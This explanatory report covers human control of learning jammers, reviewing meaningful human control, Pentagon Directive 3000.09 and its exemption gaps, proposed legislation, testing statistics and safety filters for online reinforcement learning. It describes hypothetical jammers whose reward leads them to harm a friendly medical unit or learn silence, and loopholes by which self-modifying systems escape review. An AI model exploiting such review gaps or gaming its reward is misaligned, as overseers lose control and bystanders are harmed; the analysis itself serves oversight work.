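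Supervision can still be useful despite these findings. Operators will do better with decisions that allow time for thought, such as whether to extend a mission or lift a restriction. They would also benefit from an automatic alert when a friendly receiver loses its signal. Militaries are still working out such arrangements. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said it constantly refines its human oversight of AI.

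### What would make human control meaningful?

Diplomats and campaigners often demand "meaningful human control" over weapons, but they disagree about what it requires. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, gives a philosophical account. It builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which a person controls an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is the person's own. The paper adapts this theory into two conditions for a system that includes both people and machines.

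**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. If a commander has good reason to spare a friendly radio, the jammer should behave differently when that radio is present, without anyone having to approve each action.

**Tracing** requires that people can trace the outcome back to at least one person who helped design or operate the system. That person must understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

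On this account, putting a person in the loop is not enough for meaningful control, because that person may approve every action without understanding any of them. A machine acting by itself may still respond well to the reasons its commanders care about.

An invented mission shows how the conditions work:

- **11:00.** A crew loads the restricted frequency list into a drone that carries a learning jammer.
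- **11:50.** A friendly medical unit moves to a new frequency. Staff add it to the list as a protected entry, but the update does not reach the drone.
- **12:00.** An officer authorises the drone to jam an enemy radio link for 30 minutes.
- **12:10.** The jammer learns that a wider signal disrupts the enemy more often. The new width is within its approved limit, but it overlaps the medical unit's frequency and cuts the unit's link.
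- **12:16.** A stop order reaches the drone, six minutes and 36,000 actions after the link failed.

Tracking fails here because the jammer could account for the officer's strong reason to spare the medical unit only through the list, and the drone's copy was out of date. The jammer might have detected energy on the medical unit's frequency without identifying whose it was. Its reward counted only the effect on the enemy, so the wider signal scored as an improvement. The jammer stayed within its limits, which shows that a jammer can follow its instructions and still fail to track the reasons behind them.

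The stop order restored some tracking, because the officer's reasons then changed what the jammer did. But the order came six minutes late for the medical unit. Updating the list during the flight would have prevented the harm if a filter had enforced it. An alert from the unit's own receiver could have shortened the interruption.

Tracing depends on what people knew before take-off. Suppose engineers had told the officer that the jammer might widen its signal up to the approved limit, which could affect neighbouring frequencies. If the officer understood and accepted that risk, tracing succeeds even though tracking failed. The officer is answerable for the decision, although investigators might still judge it reasonable.

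Now suppose that the engineers knew the signal could widen and the spectrum staff knew the medical unit had moved, but the officer knew neither. Nobody understood the whole risk, so tracing fails, or at least becomes doubtful, however many people an inquiry could name. Blaming the drone's operator, whose display showed rising success, would be an example of Elish's crumple zone.

The review after the mission could correct part of this problem. Reviewers could learn from the log when the signal widened and from the medical unit's report what effect it had. They might discard the change, or keep it but set a lower maximum width and require the drone to have a recent copy of the list. An officer who approved the new version would then know about a risk that nobody had fully understood at noon.

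Tracking requires the jammer to respond to the relevant reasons, but somebody still has to decide which ones should prevail when they conflict. If the enemy link was guiding an attack on a hospital, the commander might have had a good reason to keep jamming despite the effect on the medical unit. American doctrine assigns part of these decisions to the spectrum coordinating authority, which determines when to lift a restriction.

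Online learning also makes it harder to say what the officer needs to understand. At noon, the officer could study only the limits within which the jammer would learn, not the policy it would reach by 12:10. Knowing the limit on width may be enough to judge which radios are at risk if that limit is tight, but if it covers half the band, the officer could understand it fully and still have little idea whom the jammer might cut off.

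## What do national policies on autonomous weapons require of jammers?

An American officer who authorises a jammer acts under Pentagon policy as well as doctrine. The main text on autonomy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 directive with the same number and title. It covers lethal and non-lethal force, both kinetic (physical impact or explosion) and non-kinetic, which would include jamming. Its central standard is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

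The directive sets design rules for every weapon within its scope and requires top officials to review some autonomous weapons, though probably not most jammers. It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in a briefing covered by Breaking Defense that it does not ban any particular weapon.

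### Who selects the target?

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, not by whether they learn. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but a type of target does not, even one as narrow as a single model of aircraft.

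By this definition, a jammer that responds to every radar matching an entry in its threat library is autonomous, because its crew has approved types of radar, not particular radars.

The drone in the invented mission would count as semi-autonomous because its officer chose the one enemy radio link it was to jam. It would still count as semi-autonomous after it learned to widen its signal, because it was attacking the same link. If the officer had authorised it to jam any enemy link in the valley, the same drone and software would have counted as autonomous.

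Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the current text drops the word "human" before "operator" but defines an operator as a person. Software that supervised the jammer would therefore not count as its operator.

### Senior review and the exemption

Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon needs approval before formal development and again before operational use. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment the second. Among other things, the officials check that the design allows for human judgment and that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended.

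Paragraph 1.2.d(4) exempts autonomous weapons that apply "non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets", meaning equipment rather than people. The 2012 text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example. The word "some" was needed because the American definition of electronic attack includes missiles that home on radars, and those are kinetic.

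The 2023 text keeps the rule but drops the example. Horowitz described the changes as relatively minor clarifications and refinements, so the Pentagon probably did not mean to end the exemption for jammers. However, an official who relies on the exemption must now show that the jammer fits the general wording.

Such an exemption makes sense because the effects of jamming usually end when the transmitter stops, and the Pentagon's top officials could hardly review every automatic jammer in time. In 2012 it was also reasonable to assume that people had written and tested a jammer's responses, since DARPA's BLADE was still years from its demonstration flight. The same wording covers jammers that learn online, but that assumption no longer holds for them.

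### Which rules still apply?

Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, distinguish three processes that people often call "review". A legal review, which the Pentagon has conducted as a matter of policy since 1974, considers whether anyone could use the weapon lawfully. Senior review, the only one of the three that the exemption removes, considers whether an autonomous weapon meets the requirements of Directive 3000.09. Testing establishes what the weapon can do.

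An exempt jammer that counts as a weapon system must still meet the directive's other requirements:

- Its design must allow appropriate levels of human judgment.
- It must complete engagements within the time and area its commander and operator intended, and otherwise stop or obtain further input from the operator.
- Its controls must be understandable to a trained operator, show the system's status, and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
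- The service that buys or modifies it must obtain a legal review.
- It must go through testing, including after later changes.

The second requirement is hard to apply to jamming because the directive does not define "engagement". If a 30-minute jamming mission is one engagement, the jammer mainly has to stop on time and stay within its area. If each transmission is an engagement, a fast jammer could not stop and wait for an operator whenever a transmission went wrong. The first reading is more practical, but it allows the jammer to change a great deal within one engagement.

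In senior review, officials must also verify before formal development that the weapon's design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets", a check that the other requirements do not spell out. A jammer's non-targets would include a friendly radio or an ambulance service on a nearby frequency. Lawyers and testers may well consider the same risks for a jammer exempt from senior review, but no under secretary has to confirm that its designers considered them.

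The directive requires Pentagon purchasing rules to make officials document why a weapon is exempt from senior review, before formal development and again before fielding. It does not require officials to publish the decision. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which jammers the Pentagon has exempted, or why.

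An exemption also differs from a waiver, which lets the deputy secretary of defense set aside senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 text expressly barred waivers of the legal review. The 2023 text omits that bar, although a separate paragraph still requires legal review. Congress has since passed a provision on "notification of waivers", listed in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. An exempt jammer needs no waiver, so Congress would not learn of it through these notifications.

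### Does learning trigger a new review?

A new version of an approved weapon needs another senior review if it differs so much from the old one that it falls outside what the officials approved. Relevant differences include changes to its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets and the countermeasures it is likely to face. This rule could guard against a system that rewrites its own behaviour, but only if the weapon has already been through senior review.

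An exempt jammer never had senior review, so a modification cannot take it outside the terms of an earlier approval. Under a separate rule in the directive, a modified weapon that was never reviewed needs senior review unless its intended use still qualifies for an exemption. Changing only the algorithm would therefore not bring an exempt jammer under review.

Suppose two jammers run the same learning software. One went through senior review because it can also fire a missile, while the other can only jam. Both then learn the same new way to disrupt a radar. Only the first jammer's owners have to consider whether its algorithms have changed substantially, and they may have to go back to the senior officials, even though the new behaviour poses the same risk in both cases to anyone using a nearby frequency.

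Even the first jammer might not get a new review. The directive does not define "algorithm", so the jammer's owners could argue that the learning rule is the algorithm and that only the stored values have changed. They could also argue that the officials approved a jammer that learns within certain limits, and that it has stayed within them. The second argument is stronger if the approval describes those limits precisely.

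The timing of senior review is another difficulty. Review takes place before formal development and before fielding, and the directive's flow chart starts when somebody proposes one of these steps, so a change that a jammer makes to itself during a mission would not trigger it. Horowitz said that the directive also does not cover science and technology work, and the directive's definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments. A research jammer such as BLADE could therefore fly a demonstration without senior review.

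As a further safeguard, regional commanders must ensure that forces do not use an exempt weapon outside the exempt uses, or modify it to operate outside them, without specific approval. If a jammer learned to do something lethal, a commander who noticed would have to stop it or seek approval. But the directive does not settle whether a weapon that changed itself counts as one that forces have modified.

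### Three jammers in the flow chart

The flow chart has four questions, and a "yes" to any of them means that the weapon does not need a new senior review:

1. Has an earlier senior review already covered the weapon, or is it only for semi-autonomous use?
2. Does it attack equipment, under an operator's supervision, to defend crewed platforms or staffed installations against attacks that are time-critical or meant to overwhelm the defences?
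3. Does it attack equipment, under an operator's supervision, to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels?
4. Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets?

**A jammer that selects a hostile radar itself.** An aircraft's crew switches on a jammer, which searches for radars and jams the ones it decides are hostile. The answer to the first question is no, because nobody has reviewed the jammer and no operator selects the radars. The second answer might be yes if the jammer protects only the aircraft that carries it. The fourth looks like a clear yes, since a radar is equipment and jamming does not physically strike it, so the jammer is exempt however much it learns.

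The main doubt is over "non-lethal", which the directive's glossary does not define, although the exemption refers to a separate Pentagon policy on non-lethal weapons. If the term refers only to the direct effect of the signal, nearly every jammer qualifies for the exemption, but a jammer that disrupts aircraft navigation near a city might not qualify if foreseeable consequences count. For example, the two missiles that the Ukrainian team Night Watch says it brought down fell into a river, but the same signal would have contributed to deaths if they had fallen on a block of flats.

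In the case of a jammer that guides a missile, the jammer's receiver also locates the radar and passes its position to the missile, which destroys the radar. The missile is kinetic, so the answer to the fourth question is no. The question's wording makes this clearer than paragraph 1.2.d(4) does, because the question covers a weapon that "only" applies non-lethal, non-kinetic force, while the paragraph omits the word "only". The result then depends on who picks the radar and what the attack is for.

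| Who picks the radar | Purpose of the attack | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| An operator, from the radars the jammer has found | Any | No senior review, because the weapon is semi-autonomous |
| Software | To destroy air defences before a raid | Senior review |
| Software, with an operator able to stop the attack | To defend drones on a mission | Possibly exempt under question 3 |

The last row contains a surprisingly wide gap. The exemption for defending crewed aircraft covers only local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks, but the exemption for defending drones has neither limit. A missile fired at a distant radar that threatens a group of drones might therefore qualify. But the operator would have to be able to intervene before the damage became unacceptable, which would be hard with a missile that nobody can recall after launch.

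It is also unclear where the weapon system begins and ends. Treating the jammer and the missile as two systems, one of which uses no kinetic force, would not help an official much, because the missile would still be attacking a target that no operator had selected. But people do not agree on what an autonomous weapon is, as Just Security pointed out in July 2026. *Defining Autonomy*, published the same month by CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Under that definition, officials could not avoid the issue by reviewing the jammer and the missile separately.

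A drone might carry no missiles or explosives, only a jammer that selects its own targets. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapons, so the first step is to decide whether a jammer makes the drone armed. The directive does not define "unarmed", and it leaves the definition of "weapon system" to a separate Pentagon dictionary.

If the jammer counts as a weapon, the flow chart applies to the drone, and the fourth question exempts it from senior review but not from the requirements for human judgment, legal review and testing. Otherwise, the directive does not cover the drone, although other Pentagon rules may. Since neither reading leads to senior review, a service would have little reason to decide whether the jammer is a weapon unless somebody asked which standards the drone had to meet.

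The first reading seems stronger. The directive expressly covers non-kinetic force, and the 2012 text treated some electronic attack as force that a weapon system applies. An exemption for such weapons would be odd if the directive covered none of them. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the 2023 edition also created a working group to support senior reviews. A service can ask the group whether a particular weapon needs review.

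The directive also excludes "cyberspace capabilities" but does not define the term. A signal that drowns out a radio is plainly jamming, but a false message that a network accepts as a genuine command is harder to classify, because it travels by radio and takes effect inside a computer. If a learning system could select either one, whether the directive applied might depend on which it sent.

### The update ordered in June 2026

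On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy for AI in national security. The update must respect the chain of command and follow the memorandum's wider policy, which includes removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

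The same policy requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. That standard would be hard for a learning jammer to meet, because it often has to infer whether its jamming worked. The memorandum also bars companies from materially modifying, without the government's knowledge and approval, an AI system that forces depend on, but it has no similar rule for a system that modifies itself.

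The 90 days ended on 3 September, and no revised directive had become public by 5 December 2026. Nearly three weeks after the deadline, Wood and Hamilton still described senior review under the 2023 text as the current procedure. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without releasing it, because the memorandum required the secretary to issue an update but did not require its publication, and it separately provided for a classified annex. But the 2012 and 2023 editions were both public, so a secret replacement would break with past practice. Until a new text appears, the 2023 wording is the best available guide to how the Pentagon would treat the three jammers.

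Shortly before the deadline, *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argued that better definitions would not be enough and that engineers should build human control into the weapons. For a jammer, one way to do this would be to add a filter outside the learned policy. Clearer definitions would still help, because somebody has to decide which jammers need the filter.

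Wood and Hamilton instead suggest placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that review happens during development rather than at the end. They warn that testing and review can take longer than a company needs to produce the next version of a model, and that small changes in training can shift a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to interpret. Their proposal could work well for a jammer that engineers retrain between missions, but it would not help with changes the jammer makes in flight, which happen too fast for an adviser to review.

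The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command is another reason to revise its 2023 directive. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command in September 2026 to speed the adoption of drones and other robotic systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should reach an initial operating capability by October 2027, and that officials want it to have powers like those of a military service, including over purchases. The 2023 directive makes the services, Special Operations Command and defence agencies responsible for submitting weapons for senior review. If the new command buys its own jamming drones, a revised directive would have to specify who decides whether they are exempt.

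### Objections in Congress

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Hegseth that a hasty rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Gallego (2026) also warned that an adversary might manipulate a poorly tested weapon into causing such an incident to get an ally to restrict American access to its bases or airspace. He asked the Pentagon to answer six questions by 26 June.

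His letter's warning about manipulation applies particularly well to jammers, though the letter does not mention them. An enemy might be able to stage reactions that teach a learning jammer that interfering with a host country's network is effective, without breaking into the jammer's software. Nobody has publicly shown this with a fielded jammer.

The Pentagon's public reply was reassuring but did not match the directive's text. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes an official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. That phrase usually means that an operator selects each target, but the directive allows the Pentagon to field autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that can select and engage targets without further intervention. The official may have meant only that people remain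 responsible for a weapon's use.

Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 edition and has since left the Pentagon, told NOTUS he was less worried about the revision because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He thought Congress could still make a difference by passing a law that defines the human role in decisions about force. In September, witnesses told Congress that a human's approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing was about AI in targeting, but the same doubt applies to a fast jammer.

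The main vehicle for legislation is the annual defence policy bill, this time for fiscal year 2027. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version on 10 June. It would turn the directive's senior review process into law and require weapons to allow "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It would also require:

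- supervision by operators, with ways to intervene or end an attack;
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- enough monitoring data for the people in control;
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target;
- a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

If these rules covered jammers, reviewers could use the records to help find out why a jammer chose a particular transmitter. Units could learn from the central record about mistakes that other units' jammers had already made. Manual control would be less useful, because individual transmissions are too fast for an operator to control. If Congress wrote the existing review process into law unchanged, it would probably keep the exemption too.

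Some of the debate concerns only lethal force. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision from Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona that aims to keep people in authority over lethal force. A rule limited to lethal force would raise the same doubt about jammers as the directive's exemption does.

The House committee approved its version on 5 June. According to Liang, it would require the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind but would leave more of the detail to the department. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists floor action on that bill, H.R. 8800. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the separate spending bill, cites the Senate policy bill by number, S. 4784. Neither document shows that the two chambers have agreed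 on a final text, so the Senate committee's requirements are best treated as proposals.

### Britain, NATO and China

British and NATO standards are worded differently from the American ones but are similarly flexible. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares them. British defence policy requires "appropriate human oversight", and the wider framework refers to "meaningful human control" through human involvement that suits the context. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

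None of these phrases distinguishes jamming from bombing, so on their face they would apply to a learning jammer as much as to a missile. But they do not specify how much the jammer's behaviour may change before somebody has to approve it again. A British commander could argue that human involvement suited to jamming means setting limits before the mission rather than watching each transmission. NATO's call for clear responsibility is closer to the tracing condition, which fails if nobody understands the whole risk.

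Chinese policy is harder to compare because China has no well-known public counterpart to Directive 3000.09, with definitions, exemptions and a flow chart. It has set out its views mostly in diplomacy, including at the CCW. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging whether the People's Liberation Army would treat a learning jammer as a weapon, or who would have to approve it.

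## How can a system that keeps learning be tested?

A jammer that is exempt from senior review must still go through testing, so test results may be the best evidence a commander has before using it. Section 3 of Directive 3000.09 sets the American testing rules, which apply however the Pentagon buys the weapon and whether or not its central test office oversees the programme.

### What the directive requires

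The Department of Defense wants confidence that an autonomous weapon will work as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers therefore need a real or simulated radar that reacts to the system, which a recording cannot do.

Testers must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". They can't set a pass mark for behaviour nobody has foreseen, so they have to search the records of each run for oddities, such as a jammer that has learned to stay silent because it never loses points for silence.

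A further test must confirm that people can rapidly reprogram the weapon's algorithms using new data. This makes sense in electronic warfare, where signals change quickly, but each reprogramming makes earlier test results less relevant.

The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", rather than to the lowest possible level, while still meeting the mission's objectives. It gives no number for what is acceptable. Unintended engagements include unacceptable collateral damage, so somebody has to decide how much interference with a neighbour's radio is acceptable before testers can count failures.

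### Does each update create a new operating state?

After the first round of operational testing, any further change must be tested to show that critical safety features still work. Those tests must also identify new "operating states", and each new or revised state needs additional testing. The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system" (a vector is an ordered list of numbers).

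Read literally, the definition covers the stored values of a learned policy, because they are also a list of numbers. If the example jammer updated its values after each of its 100 actions a second, it would enter 180,000 new states in half an hour. Testing them all would be impossible, so this reading would effectively ban online learning, which the Pentagon probably did not intend.

On a narrower reading, an operating state is a mode, such as listening or jamming. A jammer that stayed in jamming mode could then rewrite its entire policy without entering a new state.

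Engineers could instead define a new state by a change in behaviour. They might keep 10,000 standard test situations and declare a new state when an updated policy produces a different action in more than 100 of them. Testers could at least measure this, although the directive sets no such threshold and a change in one rare situation could matter more than a hundred harmless ones.

The directive also refers to a "state transition matrix", which describes a system's ability to move from one operating state to another. A simple one for a jammer might look like this:

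| From | To listening | To jamming | To silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jamming | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Silence after losing the control link | Yes | Only with a new authorisation | Yes |

Much of the human control comes from the matrix's one conditional entry, which requires authorisation before the jammer resumes jamming. An update that removed this requirement would change the matrix, and the whole system might need another round of operational testing. If the entries were probabilities instead, almost any learned update would change them, and testers would again face an impossible workload.

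Both retesting rules apply "as directed by" the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's central test office, so an official has to decide what counts as a new state. For a jammer that learns in flight, that official would have to decide before take-off, because the jammer may enter a new state and leave it before it lands.

### What does a clean test prove?

Suppose a jammer completes 300 test missions without once interfering with a protected frequency. Let p be the unknown probability that a mission ends in failure. If the missions are independent, the chance of n clean ones in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

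(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 missions without a failure, the bound is about 1 per cent. A jammer that failed in 1 per cent of missions would have roughly one chance in 20 of passing all 300.

A failure rate of 1 per cent may be too high, because it would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure over 100 real missions. To lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one in 10,000, testers would need 30,000 missions without a failure. At half an hour each, that is 625 days of continuous flying, so in practice the evidence would have to come from simulation.

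Testers cannot solve this problem by counting actions instead of missions. The 300 missions contain 54 million actions, but the actions within a mission are not independent because they share the same opponent and much of the same policy. Replaying a test does not necessarily add an independent result either. If testers replay ten recorded encounters 30 times each, and a frozen model responds identically every time, they have ten independent results and a bound of about 26 per cent.

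The missions also have to be representative. Suppose none of the 300 included a type of radar that accounts for a tenth of real encounters. The jammer might fail against that radar every time, so its overall failure rate could be almost 11 per cent. In war the failure rate could rise further, because an enemy who discovered the weakness would use that radar more often.

If one of the 300 missions fails, the bound rises to about 1.6 per cent. Engineers will then want to fix the fault, but the count for the new version starts from zero because all 300 missions tested the old one.

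Testers can still get a bound for a jammer that learns online by testing the learning process as a whole. They start each test mission from the same version of the jammer, let it learn for 30 minutes, and then discard what it learned. After 300 clean missions, the 1 per cent bound covers real missions that start from that version, last no more than 30 minutes and meet similar opponents. It covers every policy the jammer might reach during those missions, even though nobody has inspected them.

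The bound no longer holds if the jammer carries what it learned into the next flight, because that flight starts from a version nobody tested. Reloading the original version after each mission keeps the test result valid, but the jammer loses whatever it learned.

### What each method misses

No single method gives testers many runs, real signals and a realistic enemy all at once.

| Method | Main strength | What it can miss |
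|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Thousands of cheap runs | Anything the model leaves out |
| Hardware in the loop | The real jammer, with its real delays | Terrain, bystanders and errors in the simulated enemy |
| Open-air range | Real signals between real equipment | Rare events, and transmissions the law does not allow |
| Trained opponent | An active search for weaknesses | Enemy moves outside its list of options |
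| Frozen model | The tested version is the one that flies | Threats that appear after the freeze |
| Updates released only after retesting | Newer behaviour, with fresh evidence | Changes in the enemy while testing continues |

Simulation is the only practical way to run tens of thousands of missions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey of learning in mobile phone networks, describes the "sim-to-real gap" as the performance a policy loses when it moves from a simulator to the physical network. The causes include differences in hardware, signal propagation, other users' behaviour and processing delays. Engineers can narrow the gap by varying the simulator's settings between runs, or by adjusting the simulator to match measurements from the real system. Such adjustment is hard for an enemy's radar, because testers cannot measure it whenever they like.

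A system can perform far worse in the real world than in simulation. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026), a program trained in simulation scored 1,061 per cent above human level there and 99 per cent below it in the real system. Real-world inputs alone brought its score close to zero. The experiment did not involve electronic warfare, and a better simulator might have helped, but the result is a good reason not to accept a high simulated score on its own.

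Recorded signals make a simulation more realistic. Elliott and colleagues trained their radars on 80 per cent of each set of recordings and tested them on the remaining 20 per cent, to guard against policies that had memorised their training data. They also turned off random exploration during testing wherever a method allowed it. Their results describe policies that have stopped learning. A radar that kept exploring in use might interfere with others more often.

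**Hardware-in-the-loop testing** connects real equipment to a simulated world. Testers can link a jammer by cable to a machine that generates radar signals and reacts to the jamming, so nothing goes out over the air. In drone racing, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026) combined a real drone's movements with simulated images, then flew the same policy on real tracks. The policy completed every lap in both settings, but its real laps took 16 to 23 per cent longer. In this case the laboratory test predicted lap completion much better than lap time. A jammer that has to respond before a radar changes its signal could pass in the laboratory and be too slow in the field.

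**Open-air ranges** expose the jammer to real terrain, weather and antennas. Its signals also travel beyond the range, so American forces have to coordinate jamming tests with civilian spectrum and air traffic authorities, which can restrict the frequencies, power and hours. A jammer that does not learn can transmit only the signals on an agreed list, but a learning jammer needs a filter to keep it within the agreement. Testers then see only how it behaves with the permitted signals, and in war it may have many more options. Foreign intelligence services can also listen to an open-air test, so a military may hold back the responses it most wants to keep secret.

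With any of these methods, testers need an opponent, which they usually have to build from intelligence. The intelligence may be out of date, or too secret to share with the company that makes the jammer. An enemy can also keep some radar modes off the air until a war starts, so that nobody has a recording of them.

A **trained opponent** partly makes up for this. It learns to make the jammer fail instead of imitating a known radar. Any failure it finds gives testers a specific problem to fix. If it finds none, the result is harder to interpret, because the opponent looks for difficult cases instead of sampling typical ones, so the 3/n formula doesn't apply. Like the simulated enemy in self-play, it also cannot try anything its designers left out.

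*MORPH* (2026), a study of learning in mobile networks, describes the basic trade-off between simulations, which aren't realistic enough, and physical test equipment, which covers too few situations. It therefore makes sense to look for failures in simulation and use a smaller number of physical tests to check whether the simulation can be trusted.

### Freezing, retesting and rolling back

The simplest way to keep a test valid is to freeze the model during missions and let it learn only on the ground between them, so that each version that flies has its own test evidence.

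The drawback is delay. Wood and Hamilton point out strong operational reasons for retraining models on current data from the theatre of war. They also warn that if review begins only when a model is ready to deploy, a defect may force engineers to rework every later version built on that model. Testing each version during development would reduce this rework, though it requires more testers.

Frequent releases also make a passed test weaker evidence of safety. Suppose engineers submit 20 versions over several months, each with a true failure rate of 1 per cent, and testers give each one 300 new missions. Any one version has about a 5 per cent chance of completing them all without a failure, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 63 per cent. If the engineers release whichever version passes, the usual bound makes it look safer than it is. Testers can correct for this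 by requiring more missions as the number of attempts grows, but they need to know how many versions failed.

If a new version behaves incorrectly in use, operators can roll back to the last approved one. This requires a stored copy, a quick way to load it and a record of which aircraft carry which version. Rolling back removes the new fault but restores any weakness the update had fixed. It also does not remove techniques that the jammer has already shared with other units. The older version's test results may no longer be representative if the enemy has changed since then.

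### Limits on an average

Designers can also build a safety limit into training. Researchers call this constrained reinforcement learning and usually write it as

maximise E[Σγ^t r] subject to E[Σγ^t c] ≤ d

Here r is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor, as in Q-learning. The new term, c, is a cost, which might be 1 for each transmission on a forbidden frequency and 0 otherwise. E means the average over all the missions that might occur. The system should earn as much reward as it can while keeping its average discounted cost within the budget, d, which is the most the designers will accept.

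An average can hide a serious violation. Suppose, leaving out the discount, that d is 0.1. A system with no violations in 99 missions and ten in the hundredth averages 0.1 and so meets its limit, even though people who needed the distress frequency during the hundredth mission might have been unable to use it.

The discount makes this worse, because later violations count for less. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the jammer acts 100 times a second. A violation ten seconds into the mission adds only 0.00004 to the total cost. A jammer that avoided the forbidden frequency for seven seconds and then used it continuously would have a total cost of about 0.09, still within the budget. Designers can prevent this by applying the limit afresh from every moment of the mission, but it would still be a limit on an average.

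Setting d to zero would formally forbid violations, but training estimates the average from a limited number of runs, so a rare violation might never appear in the estimate.

Average limits suit resources better than prohibitions. In *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management*, Lu, Gursoy and colleagues (2026) simulated a radar that divides its time between tracking known targets and scanning for new ones, and they limited the share it could spend on tracking. During training, the software penalizes the radar for exceeding the limit, raising the penalty when tracking takes too much time and lowering it when tracking takes less. A slight overrun in one cycle does little harm if the radar makes up for it later.

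Once trained, the radar ran for 10,000 steps in a new simulated environment. The better of two learning methods took an average of 6 seconds to establish a track on a new target, compared with 10.5 to 20.3 seconds for three conventional methods. It took 1.9 milliseconds to make each decision, while the most sophisticated conventional method took 5.4. The conventional methods were at a disadvantage because they had to spend a fixed share of their time scanning whenever the radar was tracking something. The targets in the main test also moved at only 0.5 to 2 metres a second, about walking pace, so the results are weak evidence of how well the methods would track aircraft.

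*Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates cumulative limits from limits that must hold at every instant. Most entries on a restricted frequency list belong in the second group, because a jammer that blocks a distress call cannot make up for it by staying quiet for the next hour.

### A filter outside the learner

A separate software filter can enforce a limit at every instant by checking each action the learned policy proposes before it reaches the transmitter. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a shield. The shield can remove forbidden options if the policy chooses from a list, or replace a forbidden value with a permitted one if the policy chooses on a continuous scale, such as power level. The learner should then update on the action the transmitter carried out. Otherwise it might credit a forbidden signal with the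 success of the signal that replaced it.

Elliott and colleagues' radars merely lost points when their signal extended beyond the edge of the band, whereas a filter would have prevented the transmission.

A filter's main advantage for testing is that it stays the same when the learner changes. It can also be simple enough to test completely. A band of 1,024 slices, like the one Elliott and colleagues used, contains 524,800 possible unbroken blocks of frequencies, and a computer can check the filter's output for every one. Because this covers every case, testers do not need a 3/n bound for the filter. They still have to test the hardware and make sure that the learner cannot alter or bypass the filter.

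Filters can have serious drawbacks, however. In *A Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Framework for Reliable Wireless Autonomy*, Ibrahim and Nordin (2026) simulated 30 devices sharing four channels. In each of 1,000 time slots, a learning program proposed which devices should transmit. The filter checked the proposal against a map of which devices would interfere with each other. If it found a conflict, it allowed only a compatible group to transmit.

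| System | Messages delivered in 1,000 slots |
|---|---|
| No filter | About 4,000 |
| Filter | 2,300 to 2,700 |
| Filter, plus a limit that usually allowed only one device at a time | About 1,000 |

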